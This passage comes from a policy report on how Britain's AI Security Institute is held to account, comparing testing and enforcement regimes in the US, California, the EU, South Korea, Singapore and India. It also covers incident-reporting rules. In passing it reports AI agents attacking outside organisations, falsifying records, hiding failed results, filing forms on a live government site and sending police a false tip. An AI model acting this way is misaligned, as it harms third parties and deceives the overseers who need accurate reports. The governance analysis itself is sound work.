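The National Audit Office (NAO) audits departments' accounts and investigates whether they get good value for money. It is independent of the government and has a legal right to see departmental documents, so it could read AISI's test reports and its correspondence with developers. It is not allowed to question the merits of a policy, so it could criticise AISI for slow tests or poor records but could not recommend giving AISI the power to stop a release. The NAO could also count how often developers act on AISI's findings and publish the totals without revealing any weakness AISI found. MPs asked the government for much the same information in 2024.

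Select committees, the groups of MPs that examine departments, have more freedom to ask about policy. They can call for witnesses and papers, and by convention the government replies to their reports within two months. The government should therefore reply by mid-January to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report, published on 18 November 2026. AISI's directors could give evidence, but civil servants speak to committees on behalf of their ministers. A director who thought a minister had ignored a warning would find it difficult to say so at a public hearing.

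Ministers often reply promptly but disclose little. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote to Narayan about AI regulation on 16 September, and Narayan replied a week later. He confirmed that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject, enclosed a newspaper article he had written, and promised to meet the committee in October. The committee had its meeting, but a newspaper reader would already have known almost everything in the letter.

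In September 2026 the changes in Whitehall left the Commons science committee, which had followed AISI since its early months, without the department it was set up to examine. Its official remit shrank to the Government Office for Science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). Byrne's committee officially covers the business department and its public bodies, which do not include AISI. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee has traditionally examined the Cabinet Office, but it has much else to cover.

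Committees interpret their remits broadly, and Byrne's committee published a detailed report on AI safety two months after the change. But no committee with expertise in AI is formally responsible for scrutinising AISI, so a busy one may stop doing so when another subject becomes urgent.

The prime minister, whose office now includes AISI, answers questions from the Liaison Committee. At the 30 November hearing where Burnham quoted AISI's letter, Byrne asked him whether AI companies would accept his principles, given that Anthropic had just redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people there thought intervention was necessary, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). MPs could question Burnham about those conversations but had no comparable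 opportunity to question the companies.

### What secrecy removes from view

Members of the public can ask AISI for documents under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, because the Act covers government departments. It does not cover developers or private evaluators such as METR. A department normally has 20 working days to reply. Anyone who disagrees with a refusal can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal.

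A journalist who asked for AISI's report after the imaginary attack would probably not get it. Several exemptions could apply:

- Information that a company gave in confidence is exempt if releasing it would allow the company to sue.
- Information that would harm someone's commercial interests is exempt unless the public interest favours release.
- Information that must stay secret to protect national security is exempt, again subject to the public interest.
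- Information that came from the intelligence agencies, or relates to them, is exempt whatever the public interest.

The last of these covers more of AISI's work than it may seem to, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The NCSC's advice to AISI about the July 2026 incident would probably be covered. In some cases the department could refuse even to confirm that it held a document.

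Much of this secrecy is justified, but most of what Parliament needs to know is less sensitive than a working jailbreak. MPs could learn that a company rejected AISI's advice to delay a launch, for example, without learning how to attack the model.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's annual report, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. The public cannot tell how many of these the developers left unfixed, or whether any later contributed to harm. The imaginary company's decision would also go uncounted unless a criminal exploited the vulnerability.

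The terms of AISI's access to unreleased models do not appear to be public either. METR disclosed that Anthropic could once have vetoed its review, but outsiders do not know whether developers have a similar right over AISI's publications, or whether AISI may tell a regulator what it has found. Narayan told the human rights committee that AISI often speaks to Ofcom's staff, but he did not describe any limits on what they share.

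Parliament has one committee that routinely reads secret material, the Intelligence and Security Committee. Its work centres on the intelligence agencies, and an agreement with the prime minister defines what else it may examine. If that agreement also covered AISI's classified tests, a few trusted MPs and peers could read the findings that AISI cannot publish and tell Parliament whether ministers had acted on them.

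### Can AISI be independent of the companies it tests?

The government funds AISI and also wants AI to make the country richer, and it has placed AISI alongside the AI Taskforce. Some people have worked on both AI safety and economic growth. When the Cabinet Office announced Jade Leung's new posts in September 2026, Narayan thanked Leung for building AISI and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres.

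The government also signs partnerships with companies whose models AISI tests. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). In it, the government agreed to work with the company on scientific datasets, in fields such as fusion energy, and to deepen the company's exchange of technical information with AISI. Digital Watch's *UK partners with DeepMind to boost AI innovation* reports that the partnership also includes work on a version of Gemini, Google's AI model, that follows the school curriculum, and that the agreement is not legally binding.

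The AI Security Institute (AISI) signed a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind at the same time. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared data and ideas, joint publications and joint work. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, called the research part of a broader collaboration with the government on "accelerating safe and beneficial AI progress".

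People also move between the companies and the government. Leung worked at OpenAI before joining AISI, and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. In 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research.

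ARIA does not test models for AISI, but Clifford's case raised questions that apply to both. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called the case "a clear conflict of interest" in her letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked what assessment the government had made beforehand, how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether some conflicts were too serious for Clifford to manage by withdrawing from particular decisions.

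All of these links are on the public record. That they have influenced AISI's findings is only an inference, and no published evidence shows a minister or a company changing one. AISI has published much that its partners would have preferred to keep quiet, including Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders and GPT-6.2 Astra's tendency to hide failed results. Its directors also warned the prime minister about the whole industry while the government was promoting AI as a source of growth.

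Influence would be more likely to show in what AISI leaves out. It might delay an unwelcome result until after a launch, soften a sentence, or choose a research topic that a partner likes. Detecting this would require comparing AISI's private findings with its publications and checking whether it treated partners differently from other companies, which the NAO could do but a newspaper could not.

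Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argued in February 2025 that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". Company auditors normally work under this rule and may not go into business with the firms whose accounts they check. Applied strictly to AISI, the rule would prohibit its research agreement with Google DeepMind.

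AISI would lose some access and expertise by following it. The agreement with Google DeepMind covers monitoring models' written reasoning, which outsiders cannot study well without the company's help. AISI also needs people who have built frontier models, and most of them have worked for a frontier company. Narayan told the human rights committee that AISI's new leaders had experience of national security assessments, which suggests that the government has looked beyond the laboratories for the institute's managers.

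AISI has some protection from developers' influence because the government funds it, so a developer cannot threaten to withdraw its budget. Its staff are bound by the Civil Service Code, which requires honesty and impartiality, and senior officials who leave need approval for new jobs. The government can make them wait before starting or forbid them to lobby former colleagues, though it has little means of enforcing these conditions after they leave. But AISI pays less than the companies do, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, so its researchers can expect a large pay rise if they join a company whose models they once tested.

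These are general rules for civil servants, and AISI does not appear to have published anything more specific. It could list its senior staff's financial interests and say whether the researchers who write papers with Google DeepMind also test the company's models. MPs could question new directors about their former employers before they start the job. The Liaison Committee's *Purpose, policy, pounds and pressures* (2026) raises the idea of such a hearing in connection with Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington.

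The industry has asked for more distance from ministers. In October 2023, Katherine Holden of techUK, the technology companies' trade association, spoke to the Communications and Digital Committee about the government's plan for a central body to help regulators deal with AI. She said techUK's members wanted the body to be "meaningfully independent of the political cycle" and to report almost directly to Parliament. AISI, which has a different job, reports to the prime minister's office.

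### Is there really a gap?

Ministers have a reasonable case that British law already deals with AI. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that companies have the same legal responsibilities whether they use AI or an older statistical method. An employer that uses a computer program to discriminate is still discriminating. AISI studies models before release, and regulators enforce the law afterwards. The government can fill any gap that appears, and in October 2026 Narayan promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary."

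The government sought powers over the chatbots that the Online Safety Act had missed. It also made developers criminally liable for models that can create sexual images of children. Regulators already cover discrimination, breaches of privacy and many other harms from AI, so critics exaggerate when they call AI in Britain unregulated.

But the government has found such gaps one at a time. Onwurah reminded Narayan that the science committee had asked in 2023 for an analysis of every gap in AI regulation. Narayan replied that he had not seen a single review of that kind. He was confident about the areas his own department covered, but could not say whether regulators elsewhere had looked for gaps in theirs.

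Lord Murray, another member of the human rights committee, asked whether the courts and regulators could cope if AI caused harm on a massive scale. Narayan worried that offenders would automate faster than the authorities and said the government had set up a fund to help regulators improve their AI skills. When Lord Murray suggested that the warning light on compensation law was "blinking yellow rather than green", Narayan agreed that the law needed watching closely.

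He was more confident about AISI and saw no reason to change its design, because no similar body had better access to models before release. That was a fair argument in February 2026. By September, AISI did not have access to Anthropic's latest model and, as designed, could not require it.

Parliament's power to pass laws would not have helped in the imaginary case, because a bill usually takes months to pass and the gang needed six weeks. A new law would also normally apply only to later releases. Ministers would have to defend their failure to act sooner, and voters could punish them for it, but the directors would still owe no public body an explanation for the release.

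## How do other governments divide research from regulation?

If the developer in that imaginary case had also sold its model in the European Union, EU officials could have demanded its test records before the attack and ordered it to take the model off the market there. California could have demanded less, and the US federal government had no general AI safety law. The table compares seven arrangements for general-purpose models, as of December 2026.

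| Place | Who tests | Who can compel a developer | Who can stop a release | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AISI, by agreement | Regulators, in their own fields | Nobody, for most risks | Ministers, to Parliament |
| United States (federal) | CAISI, by agreement | Commerce Department, through export controls | Commerce Department, where foreigners would have access | The president and commerce secretary, to Congress |
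| California | Developers | Attorney general, through the courts | Nobody | Attorney general and governor, to voters |
| European Union | Developers, the AI Office and experts it appoints | European Commission | European Commission, within the EU | The Commission, to the European Parliament and the EU courts |
| South Korea | Developers, with a state-funded institute | Science ministry | Science ministry, if the developer breaks the law | The minister, to the National Assembly |
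| Singapore | A university institute, by agreement | Regulators, in their own fields | Nobody, for most risks | Ministers, to Parliament |
| India | A network of research institutions | IT ministry, under older laws | Nobody, under any dedicated power | The minister, to Parliament |

None of these places legally requires a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. They differ mainly in what officials can do after a release.

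### America's testing centre and the White House

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards and does not regulate. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to NIST. By October 2026 its name had changed again and its official initials had become CAISSI, in line with an executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

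The centre tests companies' models under voluntary agreements, as AISI does. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to be the industry's main government contact for testing. It leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, especially in cyber-security, biology and chemical weapons, and works with defence and intelligence agencies on methods.

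Some of CAISI's other duties fit badly with neutral testing. It has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help NIST secure American dominance of international standards. These duties would give a European official good reason to check a favourable CAISI report on an American model.

The Commerce Department can compel companies through its export control office, which is separate from CAISI. CAISI's findings could therefore lead to an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026. But export law is a poor tool against a model that its developer offers only to Americans, no matter how dangerous it is to them.

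CAISI is also small, and its leadership keeps changing. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

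Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story in The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross's office had made the September request to keep new models from AISI. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the industry, while others expect the centre to gain money and influence. The same hope and fear apply to AISI's move to the prime minister's office.

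CAISI still publishes some research, although the Associated Press also reported that it had stopped and that Congress had begun asking why in August. NIST's list of publications includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves people's ability to do a task. But the recent assessments that name a model are mostly of Chinese ones, so the public learns less from CAISI about the American models it tests by agreement.

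### The Super Intelligence Force and the October practices

On 29 September 2026 the White House presented an executive order and a voluntary accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that JD Vance, the vice-president, praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies instead of regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". By early November his administration had not said how it would check whether they were doing it.

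Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force and that its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Trump created it without an Act of Congress, so it gained no new legal powers over companies, although its members control agencies that have some.

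In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to complete a practice form, but the form failed to load. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the Force then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, the Force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for doing so. No federal statute appears to back the Force's requirement.

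NIST, the NSA (the signals intelligence agency) and CISA (which protects civilian networks and infrastructure) published ten voluntary practices for companies and testers the next day, 16 October. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Johnson calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

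The agencies define a "control incident" as an incident in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the agent as following instructions, so the misbehavior would not by itself be a control incident. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

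Several of the practices address failings that AISI had admitted in August. The agencies recommend telling agents clearly what is out of bounds, limiting them where possible to an approved list of sites, and routing their connections through a monitored gateway. They also recommend checking and strengthening containment before restarting work. The audience includes organisations that evaluate agents as well as those that train them. But the agencies published no way to check who follows the advice, and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

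### California makes companies keep their own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a rough measure of a model's size and ability. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a report that includes its risk assessments and describes the role of any outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. The Act protects employees who report certain dangers. If a company breaks these rules, the attorney general can ask a court for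 a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

California's law gives the Seoul promises some legal force. A large developer that ignored its published safety policy would break the law there, while in Britain it would only face embarrassment. However, the company still writes the policy and can weaken it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under that rule, Anthropic could lawfully have dropped its pause promise in February 2026 as long as it explained the change.

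State officials also cannot stop a release if they think a company's safeguards are too weak. Ziosi and colleagues defend this restraint as a response to uncertainty, since acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 makes companies produce evidence that can inform later laws. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or California's emergency office, so they are not all detached observers. But Ziosi and colleagues also argue that the Act should not be California's final step, and that the state needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

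### The European Union puts testers and enforcers together

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It takes part in the same international network as AISI and also supervises companies under the EU's AI Act. Its technical staff can therefore pass a worrying result to colleagues who can act on it.

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses this risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents.

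The European Commission can now demand documents and require access to a model to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a developer that breaks the rules or refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

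The AI Office used its powers within weeks of gaining them. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to developers, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler contrasts these requests with the earlier cooperative approach, which he had seen at first hand because his company represents developers.

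On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned developers to "get their house in order" after the summer's hacking incidents. He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Commission does not appear to have fined either company or restricted a model.

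The investigation may show how far the Act reaches. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test. A company could argue that the exemption covers whatever happens during such a test. The Commission could reply that the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent attacking another company's servers is operating in those conditions. It could also point out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already a product. If the companies won this argument, the EU would have much less power over what developers do with models internally.

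Staffing limits the AI Office too. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit has 36 people, far fewer than AISI's technical staff. Britain has given AISI none of the AI Office's strong powers, despite its larger team. Combining research with enforcement also has a drawback, because a developer that gives the AI Office an embarrassing test result may be handing over evidence against itself.

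A code of practice gives companies a way to comply. Independent experts drafted it with the industry, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show that it meets its legal duties in some other way. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. This is self-regulation backed by law, since companies helped to write the detail and the Commission can enforce the result. Companies that sign the safety chapter write their own safety frameworks, as in California, but they must send them to the AI Office, which can question them.

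### South Korea's law and its institute

South Korea separates AI safety research from enforcement but provides for both in the same law. Its AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory. At the launch, the safety institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, described it as a partner for Korean companies and not a regulator.

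South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It authorises the science minister to run the country's AI safety institute and lists the institute's tasks, such as analysing risks and developing methods of evaluation. The institute therefore has a basis in law, which AISI lacks, but the powers over companies belong to the minister. Developers of the largest models, which the government defined partly by a threshold of 10^26 operations, must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the ministry their results. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents, send investigators and order the company to stop or correct the breach.

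A company that disobeys such an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about £15,000), which is very little for a leading developer. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which ends in late January 2027. An order may still matter to a company that sells to Korean banks or government departments, because these customers may not want a supplier that the ministry has found in breach.

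This arrangement avoids the awkwardness of having the institute fine the companies whose models it studies. It works only if the ministry understands and uses the institute's findings, and if companies believe that what they tell the researchers won't go straight to the investigators. A published rule on what the institute may pass on would help. Britain would need one too if Parliament gave regulatory powers to another body and left AISI to do only research.

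### Singapore's university institute

Singapore went further in separating research from government. In May 2024 it designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI Safety Institute. The centre had existed since 2022, with S$50 million in public funding. Academics there study testing, safer model design and ways to detect AI-generated content. They work with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a public body that promotes the digital industry and regulates telecoms and media.

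A university can publish work that a government department might prefer to delay, and its researchers' careers depend less on pleasing ministers. But the institute still depends on public money, and it has no more right than AISI to see an unreleased model. Its size and location also make American developers less likely to offer it access. It does useful work that the largest developers neglect. In 2025, for example, it led a joint exercise with Japan's institute that tested models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English.

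Singapore has no general AI law. Its government publishes voluntary frameworks, most recently one for AI agents in January 2026, and offers free testing software. Binding rules apply to particular harms, such as misuse of personal data and deepfakes of election candidates. The government can punish someone who uses a model to cause one of these harms, but it can't order the developer to fix the model beforehand. Singapore's arrangement is closest to Britain's, except that its research body is at a university, while Britain's is a government directorate.

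### India's guidelines and an abandoned permit rule

On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry issued an advisory telling companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested, and lawyers questioned whether an advisory could impose that requirement. Two weeks later, the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement but still required companies to label unreliable output.

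Since then India has relied mainly on advice. In January 2025 the government announced an AI Safety Institute with a central hub and a network of universities and other research bodies. The ministry's *AI Governance Guidelines*, published that November, concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now. They proposed that a governance group of senior officials coordinate policy, a committee of experts advise the group, and the institute provide testing and technical guidance. They also recommended a national database of AI incidents.

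India's government can still make binding rules quickly under its existing information technology law. In February 2026 it required online platforms to label realistic AI-generated content and gave them three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful material after an official order. Those rules cover online content and give nobody the power to inspect a frontier model or delay its release. The institute can only advise the ministry on whether to seek that power. India is also absent from the international network that wrote the July 2026 testing guidance, so its researchers have less say in how other countries' institutes test models.

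### The Hugging Face attack and the reporting rules

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was legally required to report certain incidents in both California and the EU. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but California officials said the incident did not meet their reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

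California's answer is understandable given the wording of SB 53. A developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, and must report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the Act limits to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The attack fell far short of these thresholds. The Act also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A stricter official might have argued that this provision covered the records OpenAI's agents falsified, though METR had found only minor falsifications.

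The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, but it includes serious harm to property and sets no figure like $1 billion. The code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cyber-security breaches. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One reason is the Act's exemption for testing, which would give a developer a better excuse not to report an attack by an unreleased model alone. OpenAI had a duty to report in July, but the Commission could not yet have fined it for failing to.

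| | California | European Union | US federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Law, with details in the code | Voluntary |
| Who reports | Developers | Developers | Developers and evaluators |
| What triggers a report | Death, injury, catastrophic harm or certain kinds of deception | Serious harm, including some cyber-attacks | An agent breaking its operator's limits, whether or not it causes harm |
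| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | None in law |
| Near-misses | Not required | Not required | Included |
| Independent investigation | Not required | Not required | Advice to work with outside auditors |

The voluntary federal practices have the broadest definition, which would clearly cover both the Hugging Face attack and the visa applications. They would also cover AISI's incident in July, whereas the two laws require the developer to report, not whoever runs the test.

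GovAI's main criticism is that neither regime reliably gets incidents reported, investigated by outsiders and turned into lessons for other companies. The public learned about the summer's events from independent research and voluntary disclosures by developers, their victims and government testers. GovAI therefore recommends that the laws cover near-misses and anything a model does during training, testing or internal use. It also recommends requiring developers to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it. Under its proposals, serious cases would go to an independent investigator, and the developer would produce a plan for repairs that somebody later checks.

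Wider reporting would produce more reports than a unit of 36 people could examine closely. METR found dozens of incidents at the large developers in its trial early in 2026, and near-misses must be far more common. The federal agencies advise companies to score incidents by severity, but they list a common scoring system as future work. Until one exists, two developers could describe the same event differently.

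The deadlines have another weakness. California's 15 days begin only when the developer discovers the incident. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but Anthropic could have met California's deadline even if the state's law had covered this incident. A company that monitors its models badly discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report, which is a good reason to pair any reporting duty with a duty to monitor.

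Companies may also withhold information if a candid report can be used against them. Hoefer points out that an account of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a prosecutor or someone suing the company as to a safety researcher. GovAI suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements that would give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly. American aviation has done this since the 1970s by dividing the work between a research body and a regulator. Pilots send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. It does not extend this protection to crimes or accidents, which other officials investigate with full legal powers.

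## Would legal powers close the accountability gap?

In American aviation, a regulator backs the research body, but AISI has no British agency with powers over frontier developers to back it. In 2024 the government planned a law covering both the developers and AISI, but it has since dropped the plan.

### The promise of a statutory footing

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which lists the laws a government intends to pass, repeated the promise in softer terms. By September the science department was reportedly preparing a bill, according to the Tony Blair Institute's position paper *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024). The bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, a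 public organisation that ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

In January 2025, the government replied to the Commons science committee. It agreed that AI needed its own legislation, promised to consult soon on binding rules for the leading developers, and said it would put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The stated purpose was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, so AISI would have become more secure but would not have gained the right to demand models from developers.

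Ministers soon stopped repeating the promise. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, gave the government's usual answer about existing regulators without mentioning powers or a statutory footing. Lloyd gave the Lords much the same answer that October. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill, though it included a "regulating for growth" bill to let companies test new products in controlled conditions.

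In June 2026 Lord Harper, a Conservative who opposes a single AI regulator, pressed Lloyd to explain the change. Lloyd replied that AI has many uses and that existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That is a good reason not to put every use of AI under one regulator, but it does not explain why the government abandoned a bill aimed at a handful of developers.

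Narayan sounded more open to a law in August, when he told Reuters he would look at regulation if it became the right way to secure testing, ITPro reported. By the Labour Party conference, he was saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated the law, since copyright owners can sue a developer but the state rarely prosecutes one. Narayan's argument also doesn't cover models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

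On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new law on frontier AI. He said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because Britain might lose access to the best models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). AISI therefore still has no statutory footing or powers, and ministers have proposed no bill to provide them.

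Establishing AISI in law would have some value even without giving it powers. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, worried that a future government could repurpose AISI or close it overnight. He drafted a proposal for a private member's bill, which a member of either House can introduce without the government's backing. The bill would have made AISI an independent body with a duty to test advanced models before and after release and to advise both the government and Parliament. The proposal did not win a place in the ballot for debating time. With a duty to advise Parliament, AISI would also have had to give MPs its warning of 29 November, whether or not Burnham wanted to publish it.

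The Tony Blair Institute says the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation lost influence because the government never made it independent, as it had intended to. The institute prefers the model of the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data. The Guardian is independent by law and issues guidance, while the Information Commissioner holds the enforcement powers. Under that model, AISI would answer to Parliament more directly, but developers would have no new obligations to it.

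### Ten gaps in the law

Byrne's committee began its inquiry on 13 October 2026 by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It put their evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned AISI and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee agreed its report four weeks later.

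The report identifies ten gaps and makes recommendations on each. The table sets them beside the British position in December 2026.

| Gap | Position in Britain |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Each developer sets its own thresholds |
| Statutory powers for access to models | AISI can ask |
| Independent verification of safety claims | By agreement with the developer |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | AISI's voluntary guidance |
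| Safety evidence before release | No general duty to produce any |
| Mandatory incident reporting | No duty specific to frontier AI |
| Power to restrict or halt a release | Nobody has one, for most risks |
| Safeguards for irreversible release, such as open weights | None specific to AI |
| Liability and redress | General law, with an uncertain duty of care |
| Protection for whistleblowers | General employment law |

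The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee starts from the principle that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. The imaginary release of a model that could attack hospitals shows how the committee's proposals depend on each other. AISI already had access to the model, so a right of access would have made no difference. Independent verification would have tested the board's belief that few criminals could find another jailbreak. A duty to report incidents would have applied mainly after the attack, when it could have helped other hospitals. Only the power to halt a release would have given anyone outside the company a say before the launch, and whoever held that power would have needed the test results to use it well.

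The committee does not think a list of powers would be enough. It wants the government to explain how five approaches would fit together: targeted rules for known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

The duty to prevent harm could improve accountability the most, because Parliament would not have to predict each danger. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 already places a similar duty on British employers, who must protect workers and the public so far as is reasonably practicable. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. If Parliament copied that rule, the board in the imaginary case would have to show why it could not wait for AISI to test the fix. But a court would consider that question only after the release, and judges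 would have little settled practice to compare the company's conduct with.

Other parliamentarians have reached similar conclusions. The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) in September. Its 20 recommendations would put duties of due diligence on both developers and the organisations that use their models, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). The committee also wants a new oversight body "with teeth" to cover the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). On 4 December the chair of the Commons technology committee called for urgent regulation after warnings that AI could threaten internet encryption, according to PoliticsHome's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026).

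The government's formal reply to Byrne's committee is not due until January. Reynolds runs the department the committee examines, so his interview gave an early indication of the government's answer on testing before release. Byrne responded that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

### The prime minister's four principles

Burnham had offered MPs something less definite on 30 November. He wants international agreement that

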